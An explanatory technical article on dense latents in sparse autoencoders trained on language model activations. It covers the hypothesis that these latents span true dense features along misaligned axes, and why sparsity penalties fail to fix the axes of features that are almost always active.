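# Dense features and skewed bases in sparse autoencoders

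## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what a dense latent is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute internally. Most of these parts are active on a tiny share of text. One may respond to Arabic script, another to strings of DNA letters. But a few are active on at least a tenth of all text, some on nearly half, and researchers have struggled to explain many of these.

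### Directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models are transformers, which maintain a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the list has 768 entries. These entries form a vector x in a 768-dimensional space, which is the model's activation at that token.

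Single coordinates of a network's activity seldom have one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their working assumption, which most later work shares, is that meaning attaches to directions, and a direction can run across many coordinates at once. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

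x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ is the amount of feature i present at this token, and b is a constant offset.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Features that are not quite perpendicular interfere with one another, and the interference stays tolerable only if few features are active at a time. Sparsity also matters for recovering the features. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering a long list of feature values from a shorter activation vector is feasible only when most of the values are zero, an argument that does not cover a feature active on nearly every token.

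### The autoencoder and the cost of being always on

The autoencoder has two halves:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with each row of the matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets many of the results to zero. The result is f, a list of non-negative numbers that is usually far longer than x. Each entry of f is the value of one latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's column of W_dec and sums the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each latent therefore has an encoder vector, which is used to compute its value, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that value and added to the reconstruction. The two vectors can point in different directions. In a replication printed alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine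 similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. This term does not favour using few latents, so designers have to impose sparsity separately. Their method determines how strongly training discourages a latent from being always active.

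The older method uses an L1 penalty. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss gains a term λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where the constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Averaged over tokens, a latent adds to the loss λ times the fraction of tokens on which it is active, times its mean value when active. A latent that is always on with a mean value of 5 therefore adds 5λ per token, a thousand times as much as one that has the same mean value when active but is active on only one token in a thousand. The bias b_dec can reduce this amount, because it can absorb any part of the value that is identical on every token without a penalty. The variation above that constant part is still penalized in proportion to its size.

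An L1 penalty depends on the magnitude of the latent values, which causes two problems described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). First, training could reduce the penalty without any gain in sparsity by making the latent values small and the decoder vectors long, so designers typically fix each decoder vector's length at one. Second, the penalty biases the latent values downward. If a latent with value f has to account for an amount a along its direction, the loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2, a little below the true amount. This bias is called shrinkage, and removing it was a large part of the motivation for the two newer methods.

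*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK autoencoders to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. These autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, so large latent values are not penalized. Instead, the encoder keeps the k largest latent values at each token and sets the rest to zero. An always-active latent takes up one of the k places on every token, so the autoencoder loses whatever the best excluded latent would have added to the reconstruction. Because the encoder selects by size, a latent with a large value on every token will keep its place.

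JumpReLU autoencoders, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged and values below it become zero. The penalty is λ‖f‖₀, where ‖f‖₀ (the L0 norm) is simply the number of active latents. An always-active latent costs a flat λ per token whether its values are large or small, exactly as much as a hundred latents that are each active on one token in a hundred. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds on an estimate of how the average loss changes. For latent i, with θᵢ its threshold and dᵢ its decoder vector, the threshold stops moving when the average of

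2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

over activations right at the threshold equals λ. That expression measures how much a barely active latent improves the reconstruction. A latent can stay dense, in other words, for as long as its weakest activations are worth more than λ.

In both TopK and JumpReLU training, the encoder and decoder vectors receive their gradient from the reconstruction error. Sparsity comes from the selection rule in TopK and from the thresholds in JumpReLU, whereas an L1 penalty acts directly on the encoder weights.

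### Latents, true features and density

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the autoencoder learned and for what the model represents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reserve "latent" for an entry in the autoencoder's hidden layer. A true feature is a variable that the model represents along some direction, whether or not an autoencoder finds it. A latent may match a true feature, capture only part of one, or blend several.

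Sometimes the match looks good. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, with a different random initialization, had a similar latent whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. Even so, they stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description. A good score on the training objective doesn't show that an autoencoder has found real structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents throughout the space, without revealing any structure.

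The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which its value is not zero. The densities of all the latents add up to the average number of latents active per token. A TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and k = 32, one of the configurations Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, thus has an average density of about 0.001. A latent is usually called dense if its density is above 0.1, roughly a hundred times that average. Sun and colleagues use this threshold but raise it to 0.2 for some measurements, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use 0.1 as the threshold for what they call very high frequency features. The older term "high density cluster" in *Towards Monosemanticity* can mislead, because that cluster has densities near 0.00001.

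A latent's density is only a rough guide to how often the underlying feature is present. Latent values cannot be negative, so a variable that swings above and below zero needs two latents, one for each side. Each may be active on about half the tokens even though the variable is present on all of them. Selection rules such as TopK lower the density further. The two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and TopK appeared to them to be cutting off the lower values.

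### Axes in a plane

Suppose a model represents two quantities, a and b, at every token, with a along the horizontal axis of a plane and b along the vertical. A token with a = 3 and b = 1 is then at the point (3, 1). The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling and adding them, so the two axis directions span the plane. They also form a basis for it, because there is exactly one way to reach each point by scaling and adding them.

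Many other pairs of axes can describe the same token. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, so that one points north-east and the other north-west, the token is 2.83 steps north-east and −1.41 steps north-west. If we keep the horizontal axis and tilt only the vertical one until it points north-east, the token is 2 steps along the horizontal axis and 1.41 along the diagonal. Each description reproduces the point exactly, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them.

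They differ in what their coordinates mean. After the rotation, the north-east coordinate is (a + b)/√2, a mixture of the two quantities, and the north-west coordinate is also a mixture. (An autoencoder whose latents cannot be negative would need another latent pointing south-east to represent the −1.41.) In the tilted case, the coordinate on the axis that moved is √2·b, which depends only on b, while the coordinate on the axis that stayed in place is now a − b. A decoder vector can therefore point along a true feature while its latent's value tracks something else. A "skewed basis" is any set of axes that spans the right subspace but does not line up with the true features, whether the axes have been rotated together or the angles between them have changed.

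The same holds for a subspace of any dimension inside the activation space. The dense subspace is the span of the decoder vectors of the dense latents. Principal angles compare two such subspaces without depending on the choice of axes within each. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. To compute them, one takes a basis of perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace, as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. Two planes that cross in ordinary space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the angle at which they cross.

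If two subspaces are identical, every principal angle between them is zero, even if their axes differ. Unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is typically within a couple of degrees of 90°. Sun and colleagues use the median principal angle to compare the dense subspaces of different layers, interpreting values near 0° as overlap and values near 90° as dissimilarity.

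### The first reports

Dense latents drew attention in 2024, when newer training methods came into use. In a June update, Anthropic's interpretability team compared TopK autoencoders with standard L1 autoencoders and with Gated ones, which keep an L1 penalty but determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. The TopK run with k = 50 had 261 latents active on more than 1% of tokens. The standard run, which averaged 38 active latents per token, had 13, and the Gated run, which averaged 37, had 8. At k = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these were apparently uninterpretable, which the team called a worrying sign. The team was much less worried by the results at k = 20 and concluded that the remedy was mostly to train sparser autoencoders.

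Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the same pattern a month later on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did. These latents tended to be less interpretable, though they became more interpretable as the autoencoders became sparser. They never made up more than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than eighty in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, but this share understates how much they contribute to the active latents on each token. Seventy latents with a density of 0.2 would supply fourteen of the active latents on an average token, in autoencoders where the average total was below a hundred. They would barely affect an interpretability score averaged over randomly chosen latents, a weakness of such scores that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out.

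Researchers had several reasons to suspect that dense latents were noise. Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a model's features are mostly rare, so latents that are active all the time looked like a failure of the method. The examples that activated them often had no common theme. Bricken and colleagues had also already found other latents, a large cluster of extremely rare ones, that appeared to be an artefact of autoencoder training. Gao and colleagues saw that the densest latents in GPT-2 small often came with a near-opposite partner, and conjectured that such pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure". They also found that as k approached the activation space's 768 dimensions, starting at about 256 and especially at 512, the autoencoder could move towards a solution with many dense latents, much like one that keeps only the directions of greatest variance.

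The number of dense latents also depended on the training recipe, which is probably the main reason they looked artificial. In *understanding and steering llama 3*, which describes work on a Meta model, the interpretability company Goodfire kept to an L1 penalty partly out of concern about very high-frequency features in the alternatives. But this dependence is weak evidence that dense latents are artificial, because an L1 penalty heavily penalises large, always-active latents whatever the model contains. We would expect few of them under that penalty even if the model had dense features of its own. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could reduce the number of dense latents, though they allowed that it might also lose some of the gain in reconstruction. By 2025 Sun and colleagues were treating it as an open question whether dense latents were a by-product of optimisation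 or reflected dense signals in the residual stream, and some dense latents did turn out to be interpretable.

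## The claim that dense latents are mixtures of true dense features

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The rest may be noise, or they may have a meaning that can't be found by examining latents one at a time. The linear combination hypothesis is one version of the second possibility. It holds that the model has interpretable features that are active on most tokens, and that the autoencoder finds the subspace they occupy but uses axes that don't line up with them. Each unexplained latent would then be a mixture of these features.

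In the limitations part of their discussion (section 6), Sun and colleagues write that dense latents may learn a basis that spans the set of true dense representations "but does not align with" it, because dense latents are active together so often that a linear combination of the true axes also works for reconstruction. "Linear combination hypothesis" is a descriptive label for this idea, not an established name. They raise the idea again in Appendix E.1, as one reason their automated tests for classifying dense latents may be imperfect. In Appendix E.2, they apply it to latents that track position in a sentence or a paragraph, which are hard to tell apart and may each combine two related features. They present the idea only as a possibility and don't test it in any of the paper's experiments. In section 6, they also suggest a different explanation, that some dense latents are noisy sums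 of sparse features.

Parts of the idea appear elsewhere. A 2025 workshop paper with nearly the same title, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, proposes that the dense subspace contains "truly dense language model features", but its abstract doesn't claim that individual latents match them. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, changes the sparsity penalty to remove dense latents. A commenter asked how anyone knew these latents weren't "basis directions for dense subspaces". If they were, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's own features.

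### The four claims

Suppose the model has m dense features with values s₁, …, sₘ along the directions v₁, …, vₘ. Together they contribute s₁v₁ + … + sₘvₘ = Vs to the activation, where the columns of V are the directions. Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, so each pair describes a single line. Let dⱼ be the decoder vector of one latent in pair j, and let zⱼ be that latent's value minus its partner's. The hypothesis consists of four claims.

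1. Existence: the model has features s₁, …, sₘ that are active on most tokens.
2. Interpretability: each sᵢ has a meaning that a person could state without reference to the others.
3. Spanning: the decoder vectors d₁, …, dₘ span the same subspace as v₁, …, vₘ.
4. Misalignment: the d's do not match the v's, even after reordering, rescaling and flipping signs, because sparsity gives the autoencoder too little reason to prefer the v's.

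If the spanning claim is true and no v is a combination of the others, exactly one square matrix A satisfies D = VA, where the columns of D are the decoder vectors. Column j of A lists how much of each true feature goes into decoder vector dⱼ. If the autoencoder also reconstructs the dense part accurately, so that Dz = Vs, then

s = Az and z = A⁻¹s.

Row j of A⁻¹ therefore lists how much each true feature contributes to the latent value zⱼ. With perfect alignment, A has a single non-zero entry in each row and column.

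A latent's decoder direction can be pure while its value is mixed, or vice versa. In the earlier example with one tilted axis, the axis that stayed in place had a pure direction but a mixed value, and the tilted axis had a mixed direction but a pure value.

The algebra assumes one line per dimension, but an autoencoder may use more. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses features that occupy several dimensions and argues that a basis plus extra directions in the same subspace scores better on the standard training objective than the basis alone. In that case A has more columns than rows, and the number of dense latents, even when halved to allow for pairs, overestimates the number of dense features.

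### How each claim could fail alone

The existence claim would be false if the features in the dense subspace were rare. A model might pack 500 rare, interpretable features into 20 dimensions, with one or two of them active at almost every token. An autoencoder with too few latents to give each feature its own could cover the subspace with 20 dense lines. Those lines would span the right subspace but match none of the features. The cause would be a shortage of latents, and no rotation of the 20 lines could align them with all 500 features.

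Interpretability could fail because a variable can have a specific role in a computation without corresponding to anything in the text. Lewis Smith's essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) argues against the view that nearly everything a network represents is a direction with a meaning people can understand in isolation. It gives the example of a loop counter, which one can understand only by understanding the program around it. If the dense subspace holds variables like this, a researcher could find exactly the right axes and still be unable to label them from examples of text.

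The spanning claim could fail if the autoencoder leaves a feature out. Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024) describes a model with two common features that often occur together and a third, rare one. An L1 autoencoder with three latents can reduce its sparsity penalty by using one latent for each common feature alone and one for the two together. The third feature then gets no latent, and its direction lies outside the span of the decoder vectors. A fourth latent might capture it, or might represent the two common features mixed in different proportions. Till did not test this argument with an experiment, though a commenter posted a toy model that had learned only combinations of features and none individually.

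Among dense features, an autoencoder is more likely to miss the weak ones. An always-active latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder adds λ to the loss on every token, so a dense feature that would reduce the average squared error by less than λ will get at most a latent that is active only on the feature's largest values. The dense latents could then span most, but not all, of the true dense subspace.

If the misalignment claim alone is false, the dense latents are the true features and are hard to interpret for some other reason. For example, a feature's meaning might depend on context. Sun and colleagues had a language model describe what activated one of their latents, and the descriptions were specific when the examples came from one document but vague when they came from several. This pattern could come from a mixture of features or from a single, perfectly aligned feature that tracks the current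 document's topic.

Spanning and misalignment occur together in at least one controlled setting. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known features confined to a few dimensions. Their autoencoders recovered the subspace, but the individual latents did not match the features. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, among latents that did not reappear when they changed the random seed. But those latents were active on only about 0.18% of tokens on average, so the study shows that the mechanism is possible but provides little evidence about whether it produces dense latents.

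### Three meanings of "true feature"

The misalignment claim assumes that there is a correct set of axes. Smith and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about a language model's features to compare an autoencoder against. Researchers also mean different things by a "true" feature: a variable that generated the data, a unit that later layers use, or a direction that a person can interpret. Till notes that no definition is universally accepted and uses a rough one, in which a feature must have a reasonably clear meaning, play a causal role in the model and be atomic, so an arbitrary combination of true features does not count.

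The variables that generated the data and the variables that later layers use can correspond to different axes in the same plane. Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews that each reflect two independent quantities, how much the writer liked the food (f) and how much they liked the service (s). The model represents both at every token. The variables f and s generated the data, but later layers may use f + s to predict the star rating and f − s to predict whether the next clause starts with "but". These axes are the original pair rotated by 45 degrees.

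Suppose someone tries to name each direction by looking at the reviews that activate it most strongly. They can easily name f + s (positive reviews) and f (praise for the food). f − s is harder to name because it is equally high for superb food with decent service and for mediocre food with dreadful service. They might therefore settle on f and f + s, which are 45 degrees apart. The pairs (f, s), (f + s, f − s) and (f, f + s) all span the plane, and each is a skewed basis relative to the other two.

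Later layers also may not all use the same pair of directions. If another part of the model read 2f + s to predict whether the writer will return, the model would be using three directions in a plane, and no two axes would match all three.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Features of the activations explain the statistical structure of the activations, and one could look for them by finding the activations' shortest description in bits. Features of the model are the units in which the model computes, and one could look for them by finding the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network. In one of the post's examples, ten neurons together approximate x², but later weights read only the direction that represents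 x², and the other nine dimensions are by-products. An autoencoder trained on those neurons would probably return several directions, none of them the x² direction. In a larger network, many of these directions could still look related to the task, so a direction may seem interpretable even if the model never uses it.

Sun and colleagues refer to true dense *model* representations, which is closest to the sense of "true features" as the units that later layers read. The interpretability claim adds that a person can understand those units, and the restaurant example shows why that is a substantial further claim. Experiments on synthetic data test whether a method recovers the variables that generated the data, so they are relevant to a language model only to the extent that the model computes with those same variables.

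### Consequences of a skewed basis

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text on which it is most active, or by having a language model do so. If the latent's value is a blend, it is most active where several features are large at once, and the label is likely to name one of them or be vague. A quantitative test can mislead in the same way. Sun and colleagues classified a latent as tracking position if the activation's projection onto its decoder vector had a correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with the distance from a text boundary. If a decoder vector blends five independent features in equal parts, all with the same variance and on perpendicular axes, the projection correlates with each feature at 1/√5, or about 0.45. (Sun and colleagues used rank correlation, which would be about 0.43 for normally distributed values.) If one of the five features tracked position,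 the latent could pass as a position latent even though four fifths of the projection's variance came from the other features.

The research group EleutherAI found that latents with poor explanation scores are active more often. Either a skewed basis or noise would produce this pattern. The pattern also held for latents that closely matched a latent in an autoencoder trained from another seed. Arbitrary axes are a less natural explanation for these matched latents, since we would expect such axes to change with the seed.

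Steering means adding a multiple of a decoder vector to the activation to change the model's behaviour. Adding t·dⱼ changes true feature i by t·Aᵢⱼ, so it changes every feature that the decoder vector contains. If a decoder vector lies halfway between f and s, adding 2 units of it raises both by 1.41. Raising f alone would require combining several latents in proportions given by A⁻¹, and nobody knows A for a real model.

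To steer with an antipodal pair, Sun and colleagues removed the activation's component along the pair and then added a fixed amount in one direction. This gives good control over the position along that line, but if the line is a mixture of features, it overwrites part of each one. Successful steering also does not show that a direction is a true feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates that intervening on a subspace can change behaviour in the intended way by activating a dormant parallel pathway.

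Removing a single latent's direction also has side effects. If a review has f = 3 and s = 1, removing the component along f + s leaves f = 1 and s = −1, so an experimenter who meant to erase overall sentiment would have turned decent service into bad service.

Removing the whole dense subspace avoids this problem. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, removing it replaces x with (I − QQᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same subspace has the form QR, with RRᵀ = I. Then (QR)(QR)ᵀ = QQᵀ, so the result is the same whichever axes the autoencoder learned. A linear classifier that uses all the dense latents together also avoids the problem, because its weights can undo the mixing.

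Both methods still depend on the spanning claim. If a true feature lies partly outside the dense subspace, the projection removes only the part inside, and the classifier has access only to that part. The projection also removes every dense feature at once, so it can show that the subspace matters to the model but not which feature in it is responsible.

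## Why a sparsity penalty fixes the axes of rare features but not of dense ones

The misalignment claim assumes that during training, the sparsity penalty is almost the same for the true axes of a dense subspace as for other axes of the same subspace. In simple cases we can calculate the difference, which depends mostly on how often the features are off.

### Every set of axes reconstructs equally well

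Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the dense part of an activation as x = Dz, where the columns of D are decoder vectors and z lists the signed values along them. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace D with DA⁻¹ and z with Az. Then

(DA⁻¹)(Az) = D(A⁻¹A)z = Dz = x,

so the reconstruction does not change at all. The matrix A defined earlier, for which DA⁻¹ = V and Az = s, turns the learned axes into the true ones, but nothing in this calculation singles it out. The encoder can adapt too, since Az is a linear function of x whenever z is. If the new decoder vectors do not have length one, we can rescale them and adjust the values to match, which leaves the axes where they are.

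Therefore, only the sparsity penalty can favour one set of axes over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the intuitive reason for sparsity penalties, since a rotated dense code may reconstruct just as well and sparsity "breaks much of this rotational symmetry". The question for dense latents is how much of the symmetry remains.

The calculations below assume that the autoencoder reconstructs x exactly, that every decoder vector has length one, and that each line has an antipodal pair of latents. Each pair then adds one active latent whenever z is nonzero, and adds |z| to an L1 penalty.

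### Counting active latents

Suppose the model has n independent features, each active on a fraction p of tokens, with continuously varying values. On the true axes, a latent is active exactly when its feature is, so an average token has np active latents. On generic axes, each containing some of every feature, a latent is inactive only when all n features are off. This happens on a fraction (1−p)ⁿ of tokens, so the average number of active latents is n(1−(1−p)ⁿ).

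This formula assumes that active features never cancel exactly along an axis. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, make the same assumption in their theory of recovering a set of directions from data. The assumption is safe for independent continuous values, because exact cancellation then has probability zero.

The table shows the count on generic axes divided by the count on the true axes.

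| Fraction of tokens on which each feature is active (p) | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 9.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 6.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten rare features, the wrong axes activate nearly ten times as many latents as the right ones. At p = 0.9, they activate only about a tenth more. Adding features would barely raise this ratio, because it can never exceed 1/p. At p = 1, every line is active on every token for any choice of axes, so the count can't distinguish the right axes from the wrong ones.

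The ratio is still large at a density of 0.1, the usual threshold for calling a latent dense, so the argument works well only for lines active on nearly every token. For an antipodal pair, the relevant density is the sum of the two latents' densities, so a pair with 0.45 each describes a line active on 90% of tokens. This sum can overstate the density of the underlying features, because mixing raises density. If the axes were generic, two features each active on 68% of tokens would also produce lines active on 90% of tokens. The wrong axes would then activate about a third more latents than the true ones, which is a substantial penalty.

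In absolute terms, the wrong axes for two features add 2p(1−p) active latents per token, which is about 0.02 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. Rare features are still easier to separate, partly because there are so many of them. With a hundred features, the wrong axes add 62 active latents per token at p = 0.01 and only one at p = 0.99. The other reason is that two rare features are both off on 98% of tokens, where their axes make no difference. When p = 0.99, both features are almost always on, so a slight reconstruction advantage for other axes would accumulate over nearly every token and could easily outweigh the saving in active latents.

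### L1 and the shape of the values

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the latents, so it can differ between sets of axes even when every feature is always on. For two independent features with values s₁ and s₂ along perpendicular directions, the average penalty on the true axes is the average of |s₁| + |s₂|. After a 45° rotation, the latent values become (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and the average penalty is the average of (|s₁ + s₂| + |s₁ − s₂|)/√2. Which axes have the lower penalty depends on how s₁ and s₂ are distributed.

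| Distribution of each feature's values | L1 cost, true axes | L1 cost, rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 2.00 | 1.41 |

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Most of its values are small and a few large ones supply the variance, so its average absolute value is low compared with other distributions of the same variance. Rotating the axes mixes independent Laplace variables, which brings their distribution closer to a Gaussian and raises the L1 penalty. A uniform distribution is flatter than a Gaussian, so mixing two independent uniform variables also brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian, but this lowers the penalty. In the uniform case, training with an L1 penalty would therefore push the autoencoder away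 from the true axes.

In the last row, where both features are +1 or −1, one of the rotated values is always zero, so rotation also reduces the number of active latents from two to one. These are exact cancellations of the kind that the counting argument ruled out.

The tie in the Gaussian case occurs only when the two features have equal variance. If their standard deviations are 3 and 1, the penalty is 3.19 for the true axes and 3.57 for the rotated ones. In general, for always-on Gaussian features with mean zero, the principal axes have the lowest penalty. These are perpendicular directions chosen in order of greatest variance, and they match the true axes only if the true features are uncorrelated and their directions are perpendicular.

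For always-on features, L1 can provide information about the axes, but it favours the correct ones only if the features' values have a suitable distribution. (Independent component analysis, an older family of methods, uses departures from a Gaussian distribution in both directions.) Nobody knows how the values of most dense features are distributed. A feature that rose steadily with a token's position in a fixed-length context would have uniformly distributed values, for which L1 favours the wrong axes.

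Even when an L1 penalty favours the true axes of dense features, it does so only slightly. If two perpendicular features are each active with probability p and have Gaussian values when active, rotating the axes 45° away from them multiplies the L1 penalty by 1.41 − 0.41p. The penalty rises by about 41% for very rare features but only 4% at p = 0.9.

### Why the tokens on which a feature is off matter

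The true directions in a language model are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular, and overlap makes dense features harder to recover. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) gave conditions under which the true directions are a local minimum of the L1 cost, meaning that every small change to them raises it. It also raised the possibility that this fails once the overlap between directions exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability that a feature is active. In *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2015) found the boundary almost exactly for features that are active independently and have Gaussian values when active. If only two directions overlap, with cosine μ, the true directions are a local minimum when |μ| < 1 − p and not when |μ| > 1 − p.

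A short calculation shows where this condition comes from. Suppose the two directions v₁ and v₂ form an acute angle φ, so that μ = cos φ, and the autoencoder starts on the true axes. Now tilt the first decoder vector away from v₂ by a tiny angle t. The latent values change in two ways:

- The first value shrinks by |s₁|·t·μ/sin φ, because the two decoder vectors now overlap less and cancel less of each other. This lowers the L1 cost on every token where feature 1 is on.
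- Some of feature 1 leaks into the second value, which changes by s₁·t/sin φ. If feature 2 is on, the leak increases the size of the second value as often as it reduces it, so to a first approximation it costs nothing on average. If feature 2 is off, the second value should be zero, and the leak adds |s₁|·t/sin φ to the cost.

Feature 2 is off on a fraction 1 − p of the tokens, so the tilt raises the total penalty only if 1 − p is greater than μ. The tokens that hold the axis in place are those on which feature 2 is off, and at p = 1 there are none. If two features have a cosine of μ = 0.2, their axes are no longer stable once each feature is active on more than 80% of tokens.

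More features make the requirement stricter. Wu and Yu give a formula for a group in which every pair of directions has the same cosine. For ten features, the cosine can be as high as 0.97 at p = 0.01, but only 0.23 at p = 0.5 and 0.035 at p = 0.9. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative. The comparison is rough because random overlaps are not all equal, but it suggests that chance overlap alone could make ten features active on 90% of tokens lose their axes. Wu and Yu tested their boundary in simulations with ten features and 2,000 data points per run, starting a standard algorithm at the true directions. The boundary agreed well with where the algorithm began to drift away from those directions.

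Perpendicular directions are an exception, because the true axes remain a local minimum for every p below 1. With unlimited data, the penalty would therefore fix the axes even of features active on 99% of tokens. But the pull towards the true axes is proportional to 1 − p, so it is weak for dense features, and a local minimum may not be the global one. Wang and colleagues note that when values follow the distribution Wu and Yu used, minimising the number of non-zero values identifies the true directions globally, while minimising L1 may lead to a different set of directions with a lower L1 penalty.

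Other proofs that the true directions can be recovered also depend on features being off:

- Wang and colleagues require every feature to be off some of the time. They point out that the problem becomes ill-conditioned if one feature's value is never zero.
- Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, study data with r directions, at most k of them active at each point. To guarantee a unique answer, they need data points spread over the subspaces that leave out one direction, and the number of points they need grows as r³/(r−k)². With r = 20, going from k = 2 to k = 19 multiplies this by 324. The formula has no finite value at k = r.
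- *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits the number of features in any one data point and describes this limit as essential for recovery.
- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where nearly every activation contains at most one feature.

These conditions are sufficient, so an autoencoder may still learn the right axes when they are not met. But the usual theoretical reasons for trusting an autoencoder's directions do not apply to features that are on at every token.

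### When features occur together

So far the features have been independent. If they tend to occur together, the sparsity penalty can actively favour a skewed basis.

Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Feature 1 equals 1 on every token, and feature 2 equals 1 on 90% of tokens and is off on the rest. With the true axes, two latents are active on most tokens and one on the rest, for an average of 1.9. Now suppose the first axis stays at v₁ but the second tilts to (v₁ + v₂)/√2. When both features are on, the activation lies exactly along the tilted axis, so one latent with value 1.41 reproduces it. When only feature 1 is on, one latent along v₁ is enough. The average count falls from 1.9 to 1.0, and the average L1 penalty falls from 1.9 to 0.9 × 1.41 + 0.1 = 1.37. Without a bias, no set of unit-length decoder vectors can reproduce these activations with a lower L1 penalty, because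 the absolute values of the latents must add up to at least the length of the activation.

As in the earlier example with one tilted axis, the latent along v₁ now has the value s₁ − s₂, so it is inactive on 90% of the tokens where feature 1 is on. Someone examining the tokens that activate it would see a puzzling subset of those with feature 1, while the tilted latent would look like a good detector for feature 2.

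*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this effect feature absorption. In its main example, a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B appears to detect tokens that start with S, but it does not activate on the token "short". A latent specific to the word "short" activates instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But its value on "short" is about five times the main latent's typical value, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than removing any other latent, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector.

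Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers an L1 loss when one feature occurs only when another does. If both features are on with probability p₁₁ and the more general one is on alone with probability p₁₀, the L1 loss falls from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ to p₁₁ + p₁₀. With the numbers above, it falls from 1.9 to 1.0 rather than to 1.37, because their proof allows a decoder vector to grow longer than one, which makes the latent's value, and therefore its penalty, smaller.

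The researchers confirmed the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was on 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When they let the second feature occur only with the first, the second feature's latent had a decoder vector that mixed the two features, and the first feature's latent stopped activating whenever the second feature was on. The other two features were unaffected.

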